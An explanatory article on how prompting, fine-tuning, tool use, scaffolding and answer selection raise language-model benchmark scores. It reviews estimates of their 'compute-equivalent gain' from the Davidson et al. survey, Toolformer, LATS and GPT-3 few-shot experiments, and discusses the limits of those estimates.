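# How prompting and fine-tuning raise measured AI capability for little extra compute

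## What prompting, fine-tuning and effective compute are

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and most of the computation used to make one goes into a single long training run. Prompting and fine-tuning can improve the model's performance after that run. Prompting changes the text that a user gives the model, while fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on far less data. Either can raise test scores as much as making the main run several times larger, so researchers often express the gain as an amount of training computation, or "compute". They call training compute adjusted for better methods "effective compute".

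The conversion matters to forecasters, who want to know how much of AI progress comes from bigger computers and how much from better use of them. It also matters to people who test models for dangerous skills, because a model that fails such a test may later pass it with a better prompt.

### From pre-training to use

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the model's data, code and intermediate versions. The larger of its two sizes has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model writes. In the first stage, pre-training, the model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure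 adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Two shorter stages of the same kind, on selected mathematics, code and long documents, complete what researchers call the base model.

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions, as in an exam paper. Fine-tuning makes it more useful. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning, took three steps. The model first trained on examples of worked reasoning, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The third step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems, most with answers a program can check, and training made the kind of reasoning that had led to good answers more likely.

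The finished model is then used to answer prompts. This is called inference, and the model writes its answer one token at a time without changing its parameters. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2% after the worked examples, 70.7% after the paired answers and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) raised the score to 78.1%. The extra training also raised the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but lowered a score for chat quality by about five points.

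It is harder to tell how much the fine-tuning added in total. On MATH, another set of mathematics problems, the base model scored 43.8 and the Think model 96.1. But the two scores come from different test suites, so the gap combines the effects of training and test conditions.

### One question, three prompts

An example of a small arithmetic problem is "A cart holds 48 books. A librarian shelves 15 of them, then adds 3 boxes of 6 books each. How many books are on the cart?" The answer is 51.

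A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts some solved questions before it, such as "A shelf holds 20 cups. Ana takes 4 and adds 2 packs of 5. How many cups are on the shelf? Answer: 26." The solved questions leave the model's parameters unchanged and only show what kind of text it is continuing, in this case a word problem followed by a bare number. This helps a base model because the question alone doesn't indicate that an answer should come next.

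With a chain-of-thought prompt, the user asks for the working as well as the answer. The solved example now reads "20 − 4 = 16, 2 × 5 = 10, 16 + 10 = 26", or the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. The model then tends to write 48 − 15 = 33, then 3 × 6 = 18, then 33 + 18 = 51. This can help because the model reads every token it has written before writing the next one. If it has to answer at once, it must get from the question to "51" within the fixed amount of computation used to produce a token or two. If it writes out the working, it has three easy sums to do and can refer back to each result. The response is longer, perhaps thirty tokens instead of one.

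So one model, with one set of parameters, can get three different scores on the same benchmark without any further training.

### Training compute and the scaling curve

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. For a standard language model the rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. For the pre-training of Olmo 3 that gives

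6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of this number: each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. Part of the reason lies in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no model gets below. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give the exponents for ordinary language as about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. If tenfold compute goes equally into a larger model and more data, N and D each grow about 3.2 times. The parameter term then shrinks by about 32% and the data term by about 28%. The next tenfold increase takes the same percentages off what is left. Each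 term therefore follows a power law: multiplying compute by the same factor always removes the same proportion of it. That is why steady progress takes repeated multiplication of compute, although a power law in the loss does not by itself make test scores rise in equal steps.

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, a typical score stays near chance while models are weak, then climbs, and flattens out near the top. Only the middle of this S-shaped curve looks like a straight line. Shen and colleagues worked out the slope of one such curve, for compute spent on reinforcement learning in small chess-playing models. The slope at any score is proportional to the distance from the floor times the distance from the ceiling. On a test that runs from 0 to 100, the slope at a score of 90 is therefore 36% of the slope at 50.

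The scaling curve is the fitted relation between compute and score. It describes only a tendency. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the raw accuracy of base models from different families often fails to rise with compute, while the best scores attainable after fine-tuning rise much more consistently.

### Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

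If a new method reaches every score with a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP scores as high as an older run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of the methods. Forecasters often use this measure, but estimates of the efficiency gain are rough. Those that Epoch AI collected for pre-training range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and none fully captures improvements made after pre-training.

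A narrower measure prices one improvement at a time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call it the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
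3. Estimate C', the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The gain is C'/C.

All the models should make the best use of their compute, because a badly balanced one, such as a model too large for its data, distorts the comparison. C' is hard to estimate, and researchers rarely train the larger model to measure it. Instead, they read C' off a scaling curve or get a lower bound by finding an existing larger model that the enhanced one beats.

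Suppose a better prompt raises a model's score on a benchmark from 50 to 57, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on that benchmark. Then 10 × log₁₀(C'/C) = 7, so the gain, C'/C, is 10^(7/10), or about 5. If the same prompt also raises the model's score from 50 to 57 on a second benchmark, where tenfold compute adds only 2 points, the gain there is 10^(7/2), or about 3,200.

The prompt added 7 points in both cases, so it is no better in the second. The compute-equivalent gain differs because the slope of the scaling curve changed, and the slope is in the exponent. The gain is 10^(g/b), where g is the number of points gained and b is the number of points added per tenfold increase in compute. Olmo 3's base model took about 47 days to train. On the same cluster, a run five times as large would take about eight months, and one 3,200 times as large about four centuries. A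 gain of 3,200 times means that more training is a very poor way to raise this particular score, not that the prompt saved four centuries of work. Davidson and colleagues give the same warning about high gains.

When the curve is flat, noise in the scores also causes larger errors in the estimated gain in effective compute. When Ettinger and colleagues ran the same models three times on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores had an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points. An error of that size changes the estimated gain by a factor of 1.4 if tenfold compute adds 10 points, and by a factor of 5.6 if it adds only 2.

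The gain from a prompt can also change as models grow. Suppose that, on the first benchmark, a model with ten times the compute scores 60 without the prompt and 70 with it. The gain has then doubled from 5 points to 10. Something like this happens with training methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. By Epoch AI's reading of their curves, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

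Gains also do not always multiply. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gives a factor of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. Although those improvements were changes to pre-training, the gap is a good reason not to forecast the combined gain from a prompt and a fine-tune by multiplying their individual gains.

### Two kinds of cost

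The compute-equivalent gain measures only the benefit of a technique. It leaves out any extra compute the technique needs, whether once for training or each time the model answers. A chain-of-thought prompt needs no training, but it makes every answer longer. Fine-tuning needs training once, and it may leave the length of the answers unchanged or increase it a great deal.

The one-time compute used for fine-tuning can vary widely, even between versions of the same model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including the first round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The remaining fine-tuning took 7,128 GPU-hours (0.6% of that) for the Instruct version, which answers directly, and 96,561 (8.6%) for the Think version. Almost all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning,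 in which the model had to write practice answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. The Think version's reinforcement learning processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues count 8 to 10 operations per parameter for each token, because the model has to write the practice answers as well as learn from them. That makes the stage roughly half a percent of Olmo 3's pre-training FLOP, not counting any answers thrown away. Its share of GPU-hours is more than ten times larger, because writing text token by token uses the chips inefficiently and because the chips that updated the parameters sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for answers. A claim that some fine-tune used "under 1% of pre-training", which is typical of the estimates that Davidson and colleagues made in 2023, may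 therefore be true of FLOP but not of GPU-hours or money spent.

It also leaves out the compute spent searching for a recipe. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82% of all the GPU-hours spent on building Olmo 3, and more than 91% of those spent on each stage of fine-tuning. Developers who copy a published recipe avoid most of this compute.

Inference takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP, a rule that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also uses. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a 10,000-token answer takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 1.65 billion such answers would use as much compute as Olmo 3's pre-training did. For one person with one hard question, long reasoning therefore takes almost no compute by comparison. A service that gave 100 million of these answers a day would match the pre-training compute in under three weeks. Larger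 training runs usually produce larger models, which need more compute for every token they generate. If training compute rises fivefold and parameters and data grow by the same factor, each token takes about 2.2 times as much compute.

The ratio C'/C doesn't show whether a gain is a full substitute for a larger training run. More pre-training tends to improve a model at many things at once, whereas a prompt with a gain of 5 on arithmetic may not improve translation at all. The same prompt may also stop helping on the next model, or on questions that are less like those in the benchmark.

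## The 2023 survey that priced enhancements in training compute

Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in their December 2023 survey to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. A ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark may be a much bigger or smaller achievement than the same gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so they used training compute as a common unit.

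They applied the measure to "post-training enhancements", their name for any technique that improves a model after pre-training. For each technique, they took published scores from a single paper instead of running experiments, and worked out the gain, the one-time compute used for any fine-tuning, and the extra compute used for each answer.

The techniques fall into five categories. Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives. Scaffolding enhancements put a program around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one. Data enhancements supply better examples for fine-tuning.

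Most of the gains came out above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pre-training compute.

| Technique | Category | Gain | One-time cost (share of pre-training) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | > 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | ~0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Tools | > 13 on question answering | ~0.01% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval | Tools | > 43 on one text-prediction dataset | < 3.3% | < 1.1 |
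| Few-shot prompting | Prompting | > 26 on one benchmark | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | > 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| LATS agent | Scaffolding | > 10 on programming | 0 | ~80 |
| Trained verifier | Solution choice | > 26 on school mathematics | ~0.05% | 200 |
| Step-by-step feedback for a verifier | Solution choice | ~8 on mathematics | ~0.001% | 1 |
| AlphaCode sample selection | Solution choice | ~6 on competitive programming | ~0.45% | < 2 |
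| Learning from a larger model | Data | ~10 on several benchmarks | ~2.5% | 1 |
| Generating its own training puzzles | Data | > 22 on programming | ~0.04% | 1 |

The survey's highest figures, in the thousands, belong to two fine-tuned models, Minerva and InstructGPT. Many of the gains apply only to the benchmarks that suited the technique. Memory retrieval, which lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts text, had a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. The first dataset closely resembles text in the training corpus, as Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI.

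The survey's estimates of what each enhancement requires leave out human labour and cover models from 2020 to 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Reasoning training and synthetic data can now take a significant share.

### When a small model beats a large one

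Most of the gains in the table are lower bounds. When a small enhanced model outscores a larger plain one, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute.

In *Toolformer*, for example, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They prompted GPT-J to insert tool calls into ordinary web text, then ran the calls. They kept the calls whose results helped the model predict the words that followed, and fine-tuned it on the text with those calls included. When the fine-tuned model writes a tool call, software pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

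Toolformer beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on several kinds of question. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 40.4 against 14.0. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-J's at 1.5 × 10²², so the gain is at least

3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20.

On general question answering, Toolformer scored below GPT-3 but above OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with about seven times GPT-J's compute, so the gain was equivalent to at least about seven times the training compute. Toolformer showed no consistent gain on questions in other languages, despite having a translation tool.

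The fine-tuning took 2,000 steps of 128 texts, each up to 1,024 tokens long. By the usual rule, this required about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or somewhat under 0.1% of GPT-J's pre-training compute. That estimate excludes the compute used to find useful tool calls. Schick and colleagues had to process more than a million documents to get a few thousand good examples of calculator calls.

Their detailed results also show how fragile the bound of 20 is. One test asks questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Plain GPT-J scored 3.9 on it, OPT 1.3 and GPT-3 0.8. The plain models had no way to know the current date, so more training could hardly have helped. Yet because plain GPT-J beat GPT-3, the same rule would give a gain of more than 20 for making no enhancement.

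On ASDiv, Toolformer scored 14.8 with its tools switched off, slightly more than GPT-3. The calculator nearly tripled that score, but the bound is 20 with or without it. On two other arithmetic tests, Toolformer overtook GPT-3 only with the calculator.

On the tests of factual knowledge, Toolformer sent 98.1% of the questions to its question-answering tool. That tool is Atlas, another language model, which its developers had fine-tuned to answer questions. The survey's figures don't include the compute used to train or run Atlas. Schick and colleagues switched the tool off for the question-answering benchmarks because it would have made those tests trivial.

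### Reading the gain off a scaling curve

When an enhanced model improved but didn't overtake a larger one, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the slope of the scaling curve, as they did for verifiers. A verifier is a model trained to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. It usually learns only from whether the final answer was right, so it learns to approve bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI instead had people mark each step of the solutions and trained the verifier on those marks.

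This raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 points. With an ordinary verifier, a model with about 200 times the pre-training compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. If 200 times the compute buys 20 points, and the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The result is sensitive to small errors. An improvement of 6 points would give a gain of about 5, and 10 points would give about 14. Davidson and colleagues' procedure requires at least three model sizes to fit a curve, but here they had only two. The low compute figure is also misleading because it leaves out the work of collecting Lightman and colleagues' roughly 800,000 marks, which would have taken about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

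### Browsing, choosing answers and searching

To build WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them in 2021. They found that eight times as many demonstrations helped more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion one. The gain of 13 comes from this finding, not from comparing models with and without a browser. They also had WebGPT write several answers and submit the one that a separate model rated highest. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fine-tuning and selecting the best answer together improved a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters would have. Davidson and colleagues put that gain at more than 220.

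The trained verifier in the table comes from a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that its verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered once. This comparison is better controlled than Toolformer's, because both models are from the same family and were fine-tuned on the same 7,500 problems. But at inference the small model used 200 times its normal compute per question, which was about seven times as much as the large model used.

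Verifiers have improved since. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) notes that verifiers trained on individual steps sometimes add tens of points over a single answer. The best way to spend the extra compute depends on how hard the question is and how good the model already is.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions, writes thousands of programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests, and submits ten of the rest. Li and colleagues (2022) added six improvements to it one after another. The first five changed the fine-tuning. The last changed how samples are selected, by grouping programs that behave alike and submitting one from each group. With all six, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of problems, up from 6.7%. A 300-million-parameter model with all six solved 7.5%, slightly more than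 the 1-billion-parameter model solved without them, though the larger model had about six times as much training compute.

Writing more programs helped far more. With a million attempts per problem, the 300-million-parameter model beat a 9-billion-parameter one with a thousand attempts, a gain of about 100.

The LATS agent has the weakest evidence of these cases. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model writes five programs at a time and its own tests. The scaffold runs the tests, the model writes down what went wrong, and the search continues from the most promising program for up to eight rounds. Davidson and colleagues counted 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute of a single answer. Lifland and colleagues recounted, checked the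 figure with the LATS developers, and got about 168.

Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% of the problems and plain GPT-4 solved 80.1%. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model, but outside estimates suggested that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much as GPT-3.5. The gain of 10 is based only on these scores and estimates. It therefore depends on which score for GPT-4 is right, and Lifland and colleagues found four published scores, ranging from 67% to 87%.

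Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, repeated the comparison and got the opposite result. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 80.4% of the problems and plain GPT-4 solved 89.6%. With the June 2023 versions of both models, the scores were 77.4% and 86.5%. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the GPT-3.5 baseline, which Zhou and colleagues listed at 46.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt. Kapoor and colleagues got 73.9% with a simple prompt that included example tests, so LATS added 6.5 points instead of 37. If tenfold training compute accounts for the gap between the two plain models, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 2.6, or by 1.6 with the June 2023 versions.

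GPT-3.5 with LATS was also about five times as expensive as plain GPT-4, costing $9.49 to run on the whole benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues then simply asked GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, with a little more randomness in the later attempts. This solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, while GPT-4 with LATS solved 88.0% for $134.50.

Davidson and colleagues also estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They called this figure very uncertain because they had only two models from which to estimate the slope. The set-up was also generous, since the agent could make up to 50 attempts at each question and received feedback on whether each answer was correct. That feedback isn't available to someone with a new question.

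### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues discuss most of the method's weaknesses, including that many of the large models they compared had too little training data for their size. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is about 50 tokens per parameter for the 6-billion model but fewer than two for the 175-billion one. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, adding parameters without adding data doesn't reduce the data term. A better-balanced model trained with the same compute as the 175-billion model would have scored higher, and might have beaten the small model with its verifier. So a figure such as "more than 26" isn't strictly a lower bound, because the definition of the gain assumes that every model makes the best use of its compute. The gain from chain of thought was much smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with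 newer models that were probably better balanced.

Comparing models from different families adds more error. OPT had about seven times GPT-J's training compute but scored lower on all three of Toolformer's arithmetic tests, so differences in data and design can outweigh a sevenfold difference in compute. Davidson and colleagues say that two of their 13 estimates compare different families: the one for Toolformer and the one for Orca, a small model that learned from the answers of larger ones. The LATS estimate is arguably a third, since little is known about how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ.

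Researchers also choose benchmarks on which their technique does well. Schick and colleagues picked tasks where they expected at least one of the tools to help. Papers are probably more likely to include a larger plain model when the comparison makes the new technique look good, and without one the gain often can't be calculated. Davidson and colleagues added to this bias by usually keeping the highest gain when several pairs of models on one benchmark gave different ones. The highest of several lower bounds is the most informative, but if the gain varies with model size, keeping the highest also selects the size at which the technique looked best.

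A flat scaling curve inflates the gain on the date questions, and the gain can be infinite if larger models do worse. Lifland and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and recommend forecasting the scores directly.

For some tasks, the gain can't be expressed in training compute. Boiko and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run chemical syntheses. A language model without tools can't operate equipment, however large the model is, so no amount of training compute would match the result. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent with another in such cases.

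The definition of the gain is ambiguous when an enhancement helps large models more than small ones. Suppose a plain model scores 40 with compute C, 50 with 10C and 60 with 100C, while the enhanced model scores 45 with C and 60 with 10C. At 10C, the enhanced model matches a plain model with 100C, so the gain is 10. But we could also define the gain by how much compute the enhancement saves. A plain model with 10C scores 50, and the enhanced model would reach 50 with about 2.2C, which is only 4.6 times less compute. The two answers would agree if the gain were the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and define it by the saving, so the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with C.

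Davidson and colleagues reply that the estimates are informative in aggregate, even if each one is noisy. They conclude that enhancements can provide, for little extra compute, improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times more pre-training. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that most of the estimates share. Undertrained baselines and favourable benchmarks both inflate the estimated gains, while using lower bounds lowers them by an unknown amount. The survey gives good reason to think that changes requiring little compute have often improved performance as much as several times more training would, on the tasks that suit them. The figure for any one technique could easily be wrong by a factor of several, as it seems to be for LATS.

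### What happens when enhancements are combined

Developers usually apply many enhancements to one model, so forecasters need to know the combined gain. Multiplying the separate gains quickly gives absurd results. For Toolformer, few-shot prompting, chain of thought, LATS and a trained verifier, the product would be 20 × 26 × 9 × 10 × 26, or about 1.2 million. Multiplying GPT-3's training compute by that figure would give about 350,000 times the pre-training compute of Olmo 3.

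Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns, mainly because multiplying the individual gains together gives implausible totals, but they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. Another reason to expect them is that two techniques often fix the same mistakes. On HotpotQA, for example, Zhou and colleagues found that having an agent reflect on its failures raised its score from 0.32 to 0.51 without tree search, but only from 0.58 to 0.63 with it. At the survey's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, reflection is equivalent to about 18 times the training compute on its own and about 2 times when added to search.

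Compute is another limit. Generating 100 answers with an agent that already uses 80 times the normal compute would take 8,000 times the normal compute. The model itself may also limit how much enhancements can help. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any set of enhancements could make GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

They tried to allow for the overlap with a formula. It ranks the total gains of the five categories from highest to lowest, raises the second to the power of 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on, then multiplies the results. Their totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000, whereas simple multiplication gives about 860 million. But the 0.6 is a guess, and they considered anything from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. Over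 that range, the combined gain varies from about 1,200 to 2.4 million. They describe the work as very rough and ask for experiments.

They did find one case in which gains seemed to multiply fully. It combined LATS with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. They estimated a gain on HotpotQA of 4 for ReAct alone, 400 for LATS alone and about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product. This is weak evidence, because the figure of 4 comes from a different paper, and in Zhou and colleagues' own results ReAct scored no better than the plain model. The combined system also tried plain reasoning first and switched to ReAct only after feedback from the test environment showed that its answer was wrong.

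Later experiments have tested a few combinations directly, with mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues tried two programming agents with GPT-4 on HumanEval. LDB debugs a program by stepping through it as it runs, and Reflexion has the model reflect on its failures. GPT-4 alone solved 89.6% of the problems, Reflexion 87.8% and LDB 93.3%. When Reflexion wrote the programs and LDB debugged them, the score was 92.9%, no better than LDB alone.

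*DCP-Bench-Open* (2025) gives a more favourable example, in which models translated scheduling problems, puzzles and similar problems into code for a solver. Sampling several answers helped about as much as having the model check and revise its own work. Every model did best with both, and GPT-5.1 scored highest at 91%. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) found less benefit from combining prompting techniques when models had to recognise psychological concepts in text. In most cases, adding a persona, chain of thought or explanations to an already good prompt made little or no difference.

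Some gains remain even for very strong systems. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites a multi-agent system, Sol Ultra, that scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, against 88.8% for a single agent. A three-point gain so near the maximum score may be equivalent to a large increase in training compute. In the paper's own experiment, however, choosing the most common of several answers did not significantly improve a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

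None of these experiments converts a combined gain into training compute. Doing so would require testing each enhancement alone and in combination on a family of well-balanced models of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues did something close to this for pre-training methods and found a combined gain well below the product of the individual gains. There seems to be no published equivalent for prompts, tools and scaffolds.

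Forecasters have had to make assumptions instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pre-training grows more than tenfold a year, and adds a further factor of 3 for post-training enhancements, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic. It also warns that nearly all the enhancements behind such estimates date from 2022 and 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the survey for the view that enhancements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. That may be right, but Davidson and colleagues left open how large the total gain could become.

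## Solved examples in the prompt of GPT-3

Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put a few dozen examples in the prompt instead. Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each one with no examples, with one, and with many.

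For each test question, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" typically drew solved examples at random from the benchmark's training set and placed them one after another in the prompt, followed by the test question without its answer. For multiple-choice questions, the paper compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the options. A prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning, although the model's parameters stay fixed and the examples don't affect later prompts.

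Larger models generally benefited more from solved examples. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, but a plain prompt doesn't show that exactly one word should follow. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved exercises before the one to be completed. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points and raised the largest model's by 10, to 86.4%. In another test, the models had to remove stray punctuation and spaces from words such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". With 100 examples in the prompt, the smallest model got 0.1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3% and the 175-billion-parameter model 67.2%.

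More examples didn't always help. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion model scored 73.0% with one example and 55.5% with 50.

### The gain and its cost

Because all eight models trained on the same amount of text, their training compute is proportional to their size. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 63.6 with 32 examples per task, while the 175-billion-parameter model scored 58.2 with none. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated the gain as more than 175/6.7, or about 26. The same method could have given a gain of more than 130, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model with examples scored 60.0, which also beat the largest model without them.

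But one of the eight tasks, WiC, distorts this comparison. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing would score about 50. Without examples, every model scored exactly zero, probably because the answers never came in a form the scoring accepted. If the 175-billion model had guessed on WiC, its SuperGLUE average without examples would have been about 64.5, above the 6.7-billion model's 63.6 with examples. If we apply the same correction at every size and interpolate between the 13-billion and 175-billion models, the 6.7-billion model's gain is about 15. The 2.7-billion model happened to score 64.3 with examples, which would make its gain nearly 60. The gain on SuperGLUE was probably above 10, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

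The survey's gains on the other two benchmarks were about a factor of 2. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat the 13-billion model without them. On PhysicalQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the 6.7-billion model with examples scored 77.8, the same as the 13-billion model with one example. However, the 6.7-billion model scored 78.0 without examples, so adding them did not improve its score. At 13 billion parameters, examples raised the score from 78.5 to 79.9. Since the 175-billion model scored 81.0 without examples, that is a gain of about a factor of 4.

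Examples need no training, but they make the prompt roughly 5 to 50 times longer. With 32 examples, each as long as the question, the model processes about 33 times as much text. The 6.7-billion-parameter model then uses about a quarter more compute per question than the 175-billion-parameter model uses without examples, though it still takes much less compute to train. A developer who puts the same examples in every prompt can avoid much of the extra compute by processing them once and storing the result.

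### What the examples supply

Examples might indicate which task to do, show what an answer should look like, or teach the model something new. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. The examples answered other questions, so the model must already have had most of the facts. GPT-3's French-to-English score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 21.2 with no examples to 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. One pair of sentences can't teach a model French, so the first gain must have drawn on French that GPT-3 had already learned.

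GPT-3 more likely learned the punctuation puzzle from the prompt. It solved 8.3% of these puzzles without examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues think the model learned the task from the examples, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in its training text, though they couldn't be certain. Examples with a clear pattern weren't always enough. Even after seeing 100 examples of words spelled backwards, GPT-3 restored only 0.4% of the new ones it was given.

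In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested which parts of the examples matter by corrupting one part at a time. They used six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and scored the answers in two ways. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and they repeated the experiment with five random selections of examples. To save compute, they tested the two largest models on only six datasets, with three selections.

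Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones generally lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with randomly labeled examples still generally scored higher than prompts without examples.

Random labels are sometimes right by chance, about half the time when there are two options, so Min and colleagues also tested labels that were always wrong, using two of the smaller models on nine of the datasets. In three of the four combinations of model and task type, wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct ones. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

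Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

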